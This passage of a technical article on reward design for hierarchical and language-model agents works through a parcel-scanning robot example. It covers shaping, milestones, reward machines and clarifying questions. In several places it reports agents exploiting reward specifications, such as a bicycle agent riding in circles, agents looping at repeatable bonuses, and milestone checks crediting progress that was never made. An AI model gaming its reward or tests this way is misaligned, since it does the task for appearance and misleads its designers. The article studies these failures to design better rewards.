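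However, solving a subtask without regard to the rest of the task can be useful when the designer wants a step that the reward omits. Suppose the depot's scanning subtask ends when the robot either scans the parcel or leaves the scanner room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 for scanning and −100 for leaving without a scan. Under the recursively optimal policy, the robot scans the parcel. Under the hierarchically optimal policy, it leaves without scanning, because the return includes only the reward for delivery. Adjusting the pseudo-rewards to match the main reward, as in the maze, would therefore remove the incentive to scan.

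### Subtasks that respect the main reward

Adjusting subtasks to the main reward does have advantages when that reward covers everything people want. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates these advantages in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, which ends the episode. A gray region lies between the start and the hallway, and every move that ends in it gives a reward of -1. All other moves give 0, and the discount factor is 0.99.

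The hallway is a bottleneck, which makes it a natural subgoal. A conventional subtask would train the agent to reach it in as few moves as possible, and the shortest path runs through the gray region. Crossing even one gray cell makes the return negative, because the reward at the goal comes later and the discount shrinks it more. The best route goes around the region and reaches the goal in 18 moves, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

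A reward-respecting subtask counts the main task's rewards along the way and adds a value for the state in which the option stops. If the option stops after K time steps in state s, its return is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(s)

where z(s) is the stopping value. To define it, Sutton, Machado and colleagues describe each state by a list of numerical features and estimate its value v̂(s) as a weighted sum of them. Feature i has the value xᵢ(s) and the weight wᵢ. The stopping value for a subtask that aims at feature i is

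zᵢ(s) = v̂(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The value of stopping in a state is the state's estimated value with the current weight of feature i replaced by w̄ᵢ, one of the highest weights that the feature takes over time. The option therefore gets a bonus of (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s) for stopping where the feature is high. In the two-room example, the feature is 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere, and w̄ᵢ is 1, so stopping in the hallway is worth 1. The option learns to reach the hallway by going around the gray region.

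Sutton, Machado and colleagues then gave a planning program accurate models of the four moves and of one of the two options. The program found the best policy with either option, but much faster with the reward-respecting one. With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with no option, because it had to evaluate an extra choice at every update and that choice was rarely part of a good route.

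Reward-respecting subtasks avoid the gray region only because the main reward penalizes it. If people wanted the robot to stay off a flower bed but left this out of the reward, the option would cross the flowers whenever that was quicker. The reward also omits the depot's scan. Scanning does not change the value of a state, so the feature "parcel scanned" always has a weight of 0 in an accurate estimate. Its highest weight is therefore 0, which removes the stopping bonus. A designer could set a higher bonus by hand, but using the resulting option would still not increase the high-level policy's reward.

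### Adding step rewards to the main task

Pseudo-rewards and stopping bonuses count only inside a subtask, whereas a step reward that counts toward the whole task also affects which subtasks the agent chooses. Suppose the depot robot receives a one-time reward of b for scanning each parcel. It completes the scan on the tenth time step and the delivery on the sixteenth, for a return of 0.914b + 0.860. This exceeds the return of 0.914 for skipping the scan when b is above about 0.06.

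Designers often add step rewards for forced steps, hoping the agent will learn faster. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when this works. In its model, actions have predictable results, and the agent earns B at the goal and B_I at certain intermediate states. These intermediate states are "one-way", so the agent can visit each at most once per episode. Picking up a key is one-way if the agent can never put it down.

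Zhai and colleagues count how many times the Bellman equation has to update every state before the resulting policy reaches the goal. With a reward only at the goal, this number equals the distance from the start to the goal. If every route passes through all the intermediate states in the same order, rewarding those states reduces the number to the longest distance between one rewarded state and the next. In their example, it falls from 8 to 3. The agent still takes the shortest route.

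More conditions apply when different routes pass through different intermediate states. Let h be the smallest distance between two of these states. Zhai and colleagues prove that the agent will head for the nearest one, and so eventually come within direct reach of the goal, if

γ + γʰ ≤ 1 and B / B_I < 1 / (1 − γʰ)

These conditions are strict. With a discount factor of 0.9, the intermediate states must be at least 22 moves apart, and the final reward can be at most about 1.1 times the reward for each intermediate state. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and agents in the experiments did well when they weren't met. In a maze with three routes through locked doors, agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 2 for each key or opened door. After 40 episodes of Q-learning, 90 of 100 agents rewarded for keys and doors reached the goal, compared with 3 of 100 agents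 without those rewards.

The step rewards that speed up learning can also lead agents to take a longer route. In another maze, the shortest route took 12 steps, but a longer one had more keys and doors and so more step rewards. With a reward of 10 at the goal, all 100 agents ended up taking a 24-step route. When Zhai and colleagues raised the goal reward to 1,000, the average route was still 20.9 steps after 350 episodes of training, but fell to 12.2 after 3,150.

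Rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly are more dangerous. In one example, the goal gives a reward of 10, an intermediate state gives 100 each time, and the agent can stay there by walking into a wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the agent never goes to the goal.

A similar effect appeared in a version of Pac-Man. After 1,000 training episodes, agents that earned a reward of 1 for each food pellet won 78.0 percent of games, while agents rewarded only for the result won 0.6 percent. The pellets were one-way, since the player could eat each only once. When the agents also earned 1 for every move they survived, they concentrated on dodging the ghost and won only 12.9 percent of games, even after 2,500 episodes.

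The robot should receive a scan bonus only once per parcel, so the reward must depend on whether it has already scanned that parcel.

### Milestones for language-model agents

In 2026, several research groups applied step rewards to agents in which a language model chooses each action, such as clicking a button on a website. A common method for training these agents, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. It gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so good early actions earn no credit if the attempt later fails.

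Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how much this wastes in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Late in training, 39 percent of attempts had completed at least one milestone, such as picking up or heating the right object, but earned nothing because the task as a whole failed. Their method, BEACON, detects milestones from changes in the simulated world and divides each attempt at those points. If an action at time t leads to a milestone at time tₖ, it earns

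R γ^(tₖ − t)

where R is the milestone reward. Actions closer to the milestone therefore earn more. BEACON compares these rewards only among attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's usual comparison of whole attempts.

Success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8 to 91.4 percent, and on the longest tasks from 53.5 to 92.9 percent. When milestones were placed at random points, success was only 74.2 percent, so most of the gain came from identifying real progress. Success was still 82.8 percent when the method missed half the milestones. But it fell to 23.4 percent when Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the comparison of whole attempts. They explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but later cause the task to fail.

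Other environments do not report progress so clearly, so someone or something has to write the milestones. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) takes them from a reference solution to a mathematics problem and rewards a model according to how many its reasoning reaches. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate phone apps. A language model lists the key steps of a successful attempt, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list when the agent finds a better way.

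Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to write subgoals for web tasks and to check whether an agent had met them. About 79 percent of attempts that met every subgoal completed the task. However, only 60 percent of successful attempts had met every subgoal, partly because agents found valid routes that bypassed some of them. Many of the subgoals were therefore not forced steps. Wang, Gooding and colleagues used them to train a network that estimates progress P on a scale from 0 to 1, and added a reward for increases in it:

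r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

Here α sets the size of the added reward. The table below compares each method with training on final success alone, using the same starting model.

| Method | Tasks | Model size (parameters) | Success with outcome reward | Success with milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yan and colleagues | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 91.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 7 billion | 39.7% | 44.0% |
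| Wang, Gooding and colleagues | Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 12 billion | 35.1% | 43.0% |

The gain was largest where the environment itself showed whether the agent had reached a milestone, but the tasks and models also differ, so this comparison can't establish why. When a program has to judge from text or screenshots, it may credit a milestone the agent hasn't reached. *OS-Themis* (2026), which describes a reward system for agents that use graphical interfaces, treats such false positives as especially harmful because training then reinforces the wrong behavior.

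The systems guard against false matches in different ways. Zheng and colleagues convert the description of each action and the next milestone into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and count a match only if the similarity between the two lists exceeds a threshold. The agent can earn credit for the milestones only in order. Wang, Gooding and colleagues train their progress estimate only on attempts that completed the whole task. In *OS-Themis*, one language model proposes milestones and another reviews them for missing steps and for criteria that are too lenient.

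*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent propose its own subgoals and penalizes it for clear mistakes, such as choosing a subgoal that involves an absent object or repeating an action that changes nothing. It does not reward milestones, so the agent has less opportunity to earn reward for apparent progress but also earns nothing extra for completing a particular step.

These safeguards help establish whether an agent has reached a listed milestone, but they do not ensure that a wanted step is on the list. Methods that revise the list according to success may remove it. If an agent found a way to deliver parcels without scanning them, the method of Zheng and colleagues could treat this as a shortcut and drop the scan. In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) use a language model to propose several sets of subgoals, then train an agent with each set and keep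 the one with the highest average return. In a simple task with a key and a door, a list of three subgoals did better than a list of five that also included walking to the key and to the door. The same test would favor a list without the scan, since scanning adds time but no return.

A designer can prevent this by fixing the list. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, agents succeeded on 41.4 percent of AndroidWorld tasks with milestones people wrote in advance and 44.0 percent with automatically revised ones. On a second set of phone tasks, the human-written milestones did slightly better, 63.0 percent to 61.1. These milestones were meant to help agents complete their tasks, so the experiment did not measure any loss from adding a step like the scan. It does suggest that designers can control the list and keep most of the benefit.

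## Rewards that depend on which steps came before

An ordinary reward function r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, so it can account for an earlier scan only if the state records it. Suppose the state includes the robot's position, the key and the parcel in its gripper, but not whether the parcel has been scanned. A robot that has scanned its parcel and one that has not will then reach the delivery point in the same state and take the same action. Both must receive the same reward, so no choice of reward values can express "scan before delivering".

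The designer can still reward the scan when it happens, because using the scanner is an action in the present state. But a reward without memory is the same for the tenth scan of a parcel as for the first.

### A bonus the robot can collect again

When the robot fetched the key first, a one-time scan bonus b had to exceed about 0.06 to make scanning the better choice. If the robot goes to the scanner first, it completes the scan on the sixth time step instead of the tenth, so the bonus is discounted less. The detour still lowers the return by 0.0535 before the bonus is counted, so scanning is better when b exceeds 0.0535 / 0.99⁵, or about 0.056.

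Now suppose the robot can earn the bonus again every 2 time steps, without limit. With b = 0.06, a robot that stays at the scanner forever has a return of

0.06 × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99²) = 2.87

Scanning once and delivering returns only 0.917, so the best policy scans endlessly and never delivers the parcel. Endless scanning beats skipping the scan once b passes about 0.019, a third of the size required of a one-time bonus. Below that value the robot skips the scan, and above it the robot never delivers, so no value of b makes it scan once and deliver.

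Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed toward the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

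Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1. Because there is no discounting, the agent can repeat this pair of moves until it has earned more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

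### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that rules out profitable circling. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. In Klassen's bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road add 3 to the reward for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back. Moving forward and back now reduces the total reward by 2, the same as without shaping.

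The added rewards cancel over a whole run as well. Their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

When the shaping rewards are added up, the potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If the potential is 0 once the task has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent did in between. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

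Because of this guarantee, shaping cannot make scanning return more than skipping. Suppose the state does record the scan, and the designer sets the potential to 0.1 while the robot holds a scanned parcel and to 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds 0.099 to the reward for the scan, subtracts 0.001 at each of the nine time steps between the scan and the delivery, and subtracts 0.1 at the delivery. After discounting, these amounts add up to 0, so scanning still returns 0.860 and skipping still returns 0.914. A larger potential would increase the initial gain and the later losses by the same factor.

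Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates Q(s, a) include the potential. Shaping thus amounts to a first guess about which states are good. The guess can direct early exploration, but the agent will correct it through experience if it doesn't match the reward.

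A good first guess helps with steps the task already requires. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The shaping potential rose with each flag collected. The task already required the flags, so shaping only had to help the agent find them sooner. But the agent's position doesn't show which flags it has collected, so Ng and colleagues had to add this information to the state. The state must also record earlier steps for the depot's reward.

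### A reward machine for the depot

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds this memory to the reward function. A reward machine has a small, fixed number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur in the environment. The reward for an event depends on the machine's current state. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office. The machine changes state when the robot picks up coffee, then gives a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the office. If the robot breaks a decoration on the way, the episode ends with no reward.

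A simple reward machine consists of a set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set of final states, a rule for the next state and a rule for the reward. A separate labeling function lists the events that occur at each time step in the environment. The depot needs only two events, "scan" and "delivery".

The machine starts in u₀, which means the robot has not yet scanned the parcel. A scan moves the machine to u₁, where it stays until the robot delivers the parcel.

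| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (not scanned) | Scan | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (not scanned) | Delivery | End | 0 |
| u₁ (scanned) | Another scan | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (scanned) | Delivery | End | 1 |

Nothing else changes the machine's state or earns a reward. The key needs no entry, because the robot can't deliver without it. Scanning and delivering now returns 0.860, while skipping the scan or scanning forever returns 0. The robot is now rewarded only for delivering a scanned parcel, so the scan is a forced step and the designer no longer has to find the right size for a bonus. A designer who preferred a bonus could attach it to the move from u₀ to u₁. The robot could collect it only once, since no event leads back to u₀.

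The reward depends on the past, but Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an environment with states S and a reward machine with states U together form an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (s, u). A policy earns the same expected return in this MDP as in the original problem. The robot must observe u as well as s, or it won't know at the key's hook whether it still has to visit the scanner.

A machine has a finite number of states, so there are some requirements it can't check. It can reward a robot for scanning exactly three times by using one state for each count, but it can't check that the robot has made as many scans as deliveries if the number of parcels is unlimited. The machine also relies on its labeling function, so if that function registers a scan that never took place, the machine still moves to u₁.

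Designers can write requirements like this in temporal logic, a notation for stating the order in which events must happen, and then translate them into reward machines. Some researchers instead give the formulas directly to trained agents.

### Learning with a reward machine

The new reward is harder to find by chance than a reward for any delivery, since the robot must now scan, fetch the key and deliver in the same run. Toro Icarte and colleagues make up for this by letting the agent use the machine's rules to work out, after each time step, what would have happened in each of the machine's other states. The agent learns from those imagined cases too. If the depot robot delivers an unscanned parcel, it earns 0, but the same movements would have earned 1 in state u₁, so the robot learns how to deliver before it has ever scanned anything. With Q-learning, this method still converges to an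 optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Another of their methods trains one option for each move between machine states. The depot robot would learn one option to get from u₀ to u₁ and another to get from u₁ to the end. Each option receives a pseudo-reward for causing the intended move and a penalty for causing a different one, while the high-level policy learns from the machine's own reward. Designers can leave out options that lead to failure, such as delivering while the machine is in u₀.

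Like the Exit subtask in Dietterich's maze, these options can lead to a worse overall policy, because each tries to change the machine's state as soon as possible. Suppose the depot had a second scanner beside the key. Scanning there would take 7 time steps instead of 6, but the robot could deliver on the fourteenth time step, for a return of 0.878. The scanning option would still choose the nearer scanner, so the robot would scan the parcel but deliver it a little later, for a return of 0.860.

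Once the reward requires a scan, shaping becomes useful again because it can help the robot discover the scan without changing which policy is best. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the reward machine by treating it as a small MDP.

### Machines that call other machines

A longer task can need a large reward machine. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, let one machine call another. When the called machine finishes successfully, control returns to the machine that called it. In their version of Minecraft, making a book requires getting paper and leather, in either order, and then combining them. Paper and leather each have a small machine, and the machine for the book calls both. The machine for a map can also call the paper machine.

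A depot could use a hierarchy of machines if each parcel needed weighing and labeling as well as a scan. The designer would write one machine for preparing a parcel and call it wherever a larger task included that work. Without the hierarchy, a single machine for the whole task would need a separate copy of the preparation states in place of each call.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that for every hierarchy, there is a single machine that accepts and rejects the same runs. That machine can have exponentially more states as the number of levels in the hierarchy grows. Hierarchies therefore cannot express more requirements than single machines can, but they can be far shorter to write and easier to learn.

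Furelos-Blanco and colleagues gave a learning program records of the events in each run, labeled by whether the run had succeeded, and had it construct the machines. For a simple task with two levels, collecting milk in a bucket, the program learned a hierarchy in 1.5 seconds and a single machine in 3.2 seconds. Three earlier methods took between 17 and 348 seconds. For the book task and two harder ones, the program learned hierarchies in a few minutes at most, but could not learn a useful single machine within the two-hour limit.

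They also compared agents that received machines written by hand. On the milk task, agents learned at similar speeds with a hierarchy or a single machine. On the harder tasks, agents with a hierarchy learned faster, because each call gave them a smaller problem with an earlier reward.

A machine learned from successful runs can still omit a required step, though. If the depot's records count every delivery as a success, whether or not the robot scanned the parcel, the smallest machine that fits them has no state for the scan. Someone would first have to label the unscanned deliveries as failures.

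With a reward machine, the robot can still skip the scan but gets no reward if it does, so it has to learn not to skip it. Parr and Russell's hierarchical abstract machines can prevent the robot from skipping the scan by restricting its actions.

### Separate rewards for each level

Writing a reward machine requires a designer to choose events, states and transitions. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, instead start from a description in ordinary English and have a language model write the reward as program code. They divide the reward between the two levels of a hierarchical agent:

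- r_L(s, o, a) is the low-level reward for taking action a in state s while carrying out option o.
- r_H(o⁻, s, o) is the high-level reward for choosing option o in state s when the previous option was o⁻.

The low-level reward, r_L, covers how the agent performs a subtask, such as staying away from a stool while it carries an egg. The high-level reward, r_H, covers which subtask comes next. The agent adds r_L to the pseudo-reward for completing the option and r_H to the reward for the task, so it still has a reason to complete both.

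Qian and colleagues claim that these rewards are strictly more expressive than a "flat" reward r(s, a). Their proof uses two options, o₁ and o₁′, that both lead to the same state. The designer wants the agent to continue with o₂ after o₁ but with o₂′ after o₁′. A flat reward can't favor different continuations because the state is the same in both cases, but r_H can because it takes the previous option as an input. Similarly, r_L can give the same action different rewards under different options.

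Their method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards, gives the language model GPT-4o a description of the task, parts of the environment's code, a list of the available options and actions, and the required behavior. It also gives the approximate size of the task reward, so that the new reward can influence training without outweighing the task. GPT-4o writes eight versions of r_L. A program discards those with syntax errors or references to variables that don't exist, and the method trains a set of low-level policies with each remaining version. Policies that complete their subtasks well enough go on to the next stage, where GPT-4o writes eight versions of r_H to train the high-level policy. The method keeps the results that also earn enough task reward.

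### Supplies, eggs and salad

Qian and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, repeating the eight attempts three times in each. In Rescue World, a robot delivers food and medical supplies. It must finish delivering one type before starting the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying something. One r_H that GPT-4o wrote gave the robot a reward of 5 for picking up the same type of supply it had just delivered, compared with a task reward of 30 per delivery.

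In iTHOR, a simulated home, an agent must move apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between the two. It must also avoid a stool, but only when dealing with eggs. In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad and must chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce. Kitchen came with low-level policies, so GPT-4o wrote only a high-level reward.

The table shows how often agents followed the high-level requirement as well as possible, which Qian and colleagues call expert-level alignment. For both kinds of reward from GPT-4o, the table includes only runs that completed the task.

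| Environment | Task reward only | With flat reward | With two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 20.00% | 12.50% | 76.92% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 87.50% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.00% | 92.86% |

In Rescue World, the flat reward did no better than adding no reward, and Qian and colleagues attribute its few successes to coincidence. It did better on the danger zones because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something. There, 62.50 percent of runs reached expert level with the flat reward, against 76.92 percent with the two-level reward. The samples are small. With at most 24 candidates, 76.92 percent must be 10 runs out of 13.

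They also asked people to judge the results. Thirty participants passed the attention checks, half for Rescue World and half for Kitchen. Each read the required behavior, watched videos of agents that had completed the task, and rated how well each agent complied from 1 to 5. The two-level agents averaged 4.76 for sticking to one type of supply and 4.47 for the chopping order, while the flat ones averaged 2.42 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar. The study is good evidence that people can see the difference, but it tested only requirements that someone had already put into words.

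### What the previous option adds

The proof of greater expressiveness depends on keeping the state fixed. Qian and colleagues' own description of the high-level problem uses pairs (o⁻, s) as its states. Calling such a pair s̄ gives

r_H(o⁻, s, o) = r̄(s̄, o)

This is an ordinary reward on a larger state, just as a reward machine is an ordinary reward on pairs (s, u). The low-level reward also becomes ordinary once the state includes the current option. Two-level rewards can therefore express more than flat rewards only if the flat rewards lack this information. For Rescue World, adding the type of the last delivery to the state would be enough.

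The prompts told GPT-4o not to store anything between calls to the reward function, and only the two-level version received the previous option as an input, so flat rewards had no record of it. One flat reward for Rescue World set the last delivered type to −1, with a comment that the real value should be inferred from context. No supply has that code, so the robot could never earn the bonus. Even when experts wrote the rewards, flat ones never produced expert-level high-level alignment in Rescue World or iTHOR, while two-level ones always did. The comparisons between flat and two-level rewards in these two environments therefore mainly measure the benefit of remembering the previous option.

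Kitchen is a better test of the hierarchy, because the state already shows which ingredients the agent has chopped. Expert-written flat and two-level rewards both reached expert level in every run. When GPT-4o wrote the rewards, flat rewards reached expert level in 10.00 percent of runs and two-level rewards in 92.86 percent. A flat reward has to compute from grid coordinates whether the agent is chopping an onion, whereas a two-level reward can refer to the option "Chop Onion". The hierarchy made the requirement much easier to write correctly, although a flat reward could already express it.

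Separate rewards can also lead the agent to learn different behavior than it would from a single flat reward with the same information. The low-level penalty for entering a danger zone trains only the low-level policy. If that penalty were part of a single reward, the high-level policy might start avoiding deliveries that require crossing such a zone.

Remembering only one option is a limitation in the depot. If the robot fetches the key and then chooses delivery, the previous option is fetching the key, whether or not the robot scanned the parcel earlier. Unless the state records the scan, r_H must give delivery the same reward in both cases. The designer could reward delivery only when it directly follows a scan. That would work if the robot fetched the key first, but it would impose an order the operators never asked for. The reward machine accepts either order because u₁ lasts until the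 delivery. Qian and colleagues did not compare their method with reward machines, or with flat rewards that had access to the same history.

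## The view that the agent should infer unstated steps or ask about them

Task graphs, milestones and reward machines can all require a scan, but only if a designer thinks to include it. Even a careful manager has no reason to write a scan into the reward if they believe the delivery door checks for one. Some researchers therefore want the agent itself to look for omitted steps.

The agent gets little warning that a required step is missing from its instructions, because it can still finish the task without that step. When Huang and colleagues made constraints unclear or left them out, the completion rate of language-model agents fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points.

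Asking the user a general question is unlikely to reveal an unstated step. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a user who asks a robot for tea. If the robot asks whether that is all the user wants, the user won't think to add that the tea should contain water, because they have never imagined tea without it. But they could easily answer if the robot asked whether it may leave out the water. The agent therefore needs a way to come up with specific steps to ask about.

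### Finding candidates in the user's beliefs

Tulli and colleagues look for unstated steps among the bottlenecks in the user's model of the world, whether or not those bottlenecks exist. In their example, a tourist doesn't know about the metro, so the river crossing and the city center are bottlenecks in the tourist's model but not in the agent's.

The agent doesn't know exactly what the tourist believes, so it starts with a set of possible user models, which differ in their transitions. The set can be infinite, since a transition probability can take any value between 0 and 1. But bottlenecks depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Tulli and colleagues therefore replace each action that has several possible outcomes with several actions, each with one certain outcome. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many of these simplified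 models, and they have the same bottlenecks as the originals.

The agent then runs a penalty test on each state. Suppose it assigns a reward of 1 for reaching the museum and −2 for entering the center. If every route passes through the center, any trip to the museum has a negative return, so the best policy is to stay away, with a return of 0. If some route avoids the center, the best policy takes it and has a positive return. The center is therefore a bottleneck exactly when the optimal value of the starting state, V\*(s₀), is not above 0. Any values work as long as the penalty is larger than the reward.

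The agent runs this test on every state in every simplified model. Any state that is a bottleneck in at least one model becomes a candidate for an unstated subgoal.

### Doing everything, if possible

Next, the agent checks in its own model whether it can visit all the candidates on the way to the goal. It extends the state with a record of the candidates it has visited and counts the goal as reached only if the record is complete. This resembles a reward machine and multiplies the number of states by up to 2ᵏ for k candidates. The agent also runs a second penalty test, limited to the actions the policy would take, to check that no chance outcome lets it reach the goal without visiting a candidate.

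If the robot can visit all the candidates, it does so and asks nothing. The depot robot would scan every parcel without consulting the manager if its set of user models included one in which the door checks for a scan. This spares the manager a question, but the robot also carries out candidate steps that nobody wants. For example, a tourist who would have been happy to take the metro may have to take a long walk.

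If the robot can't visit all the candidates, it searches for the largest sets it can visit. It starts with all the candidates, drops one at a time, and stops when it can visit the rest. It then has to find out which candidates the user cares about.

### Which question comes first

Tulli and colleagues treat the choice of questions as another MDP. Its states record which candidates the user has confirmed or ruled out. Each action is a question about one candidate and carries a large penalty. The robot stops asking once it can achieve every candidate the user has not ruled out. It also stops if it can't achieve all the confirmed ones, since no policy would then be acceptable.

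*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* describes an earlier method with a similar aim for side effects. A robot asks, for example, whether it may move a box, and tries to find a safe policy or prove that none exists with as few questions as possible.

The MDP for questions grows quickly with the number of candidates. Each candidate can be confirmed, ruled out or still open, so 12 candidates give 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Tulli and colleagues prove that the robot can always start with the candidates it cannot reach, which reduces this number. If 4 of the 12 are unreachable, the robot has to plan its questions only for the other 8, which have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

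The proof compares asking about a candidate the robot can't reach with asking about one it can. If the user confirms an unreachable candidate, the robot can stop, because it cannot satisfy the user. If the user rules that candidate out, the robot may be able to achieve everything that is left. If the robot asks about a reachable candidate instead, at least one of the possible answers means it must ask again, because the unreachable candidate is still unresolved.

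Suppose the depot manager believes that the only way to the delivery room is a corridor past a sign-off desk, a scanner and a scale, so all three are bottlenecks in the manager's model. In reality the desk is up a flight of stairs that the robot can't climb, and the robot can bypass the scanner and the scale. The manager is equally likely to want or not want each step, independently of the others.

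If the robot can visit the scanner and the scale on one route, it only needs to ask about the desk. If the manager doesn't need a sign-off, the robot scans, weighs and delivers the parcel. If the manager does need one, the robot reports that it can't do the job. If it had asked about the scanner first, it would still have needed to ask about the desk.

Now suppose the scanner and the scale are in separate one-way corridors, so the robot can visit only one of them. It asks about the desk and stops half the time, when the manager wants a sign-off. Otherwise it asks about the scanner. If the manager doesn't need a scan, the robot takes the corridor with the scale. If the manager does need one, the robot must also ask about the scale. The expected number of questions is

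½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75

| Order of questions | Scanner and scale on one route | Scanner and scale in separate corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Desk first | 1 | 1.75 |
| Scanner first | 2 | 2.25 |
| All three, whatever the answers | 3 | 3 |

These results depend on yes and no being equally likely, as Tulli and colleagues explicitly assume in a January 2025 version of the paper. Suppose instead that the manager wants the scan and the weighing with probability 0.9 each and the sign-off with probability 0.1. With separate corridors, starting with the desk takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the scanner first, and then about the scale if the answer is yes, takes only 2.09, because two yeses are likely, and they show that the task is impossible without a question about the desk. A robot with good estimates of what people want should therefore not always start with the unreachable candidates.

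### Experiments on small grids

Tulli and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of grid: a maze, four connected rooms, a grid with puddles to avoid, and a grid with valuable and dangerous rocks. They compared it with a robot that asks about every bottleneck. The table gives the average number of questions for their method, followed by the number for the comparison robot.

| Environment | 16 states | 36 states | 64 states |
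|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 vs. 3.9 | 3.8 vs. 6.8 | 3.2 vs. 11.6 |
| Four rooms | 2.0 vs. 3.7 | 3.2 vs. 3.7 | 3.2 vs. 3.2 |
| Puddles | 3.3 vs. 4.8 | 4.3 vs. 7.7 | about 3.2 vs. 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 vs. 4.8 | 4.1 vs. 6.9 | about 3.2 vs. 11.6 |

The method saved the most questions in the largest grids, except in the four rooms, where it saved none. The averages are rough because each configuration had only three runs. In the 36-state maze, for instance, the comparison robot's average of 6.8 had a standard deviation of 3.9.

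Computing time is a more serious limit. In the 64-state grids, working out which candidates the robot could achieve took more than five minutes on a server with 64 processor cores. Obstacles also slowed the method down. The whole process took at most 9.2 seconds when they covered 10 percent of the grid, but up to 50.7 seconds when they covered 15 percent. A depot with 100 positions has 400 states once the state also records the key and the scan, so the exact method would need faster approximations even there, which Tulli and colleagues list as future work.

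### Which robot people would buy

Tulli and colleagues also asked 54 people to choose between two robots. In one scenario, 28 participants wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, because they believed they had to take a ferry. In the other, 26 participants wanted coffee and expected dark roast beans from the shelf, because they believed the robot couldn't get into the fridge or pantry, where the light roast was. One robot asked about every possible location or action, which took 22 questions for the museum and 5 for the coffee. The other asked one question about a critical bottleneck. Participants saw the questions, watched a video of each robot doing the task, and said which one they would buy.

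The robot with one question won 37 of the 54 choices (68.5 percent, p = 0.009). It won 20 of 28 in the museum scenario and 17 of 26 in the coffee scenario, though the coffee result was not statistically significant on its own.

This is reasonable evidence that people dislike long questionnaires. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the right question, since participants might have preferred any robot that asked only once. The scenarios also gave participants their mistaken beliefs, so the study did not test whether a robot could discover beliefs that people already held.

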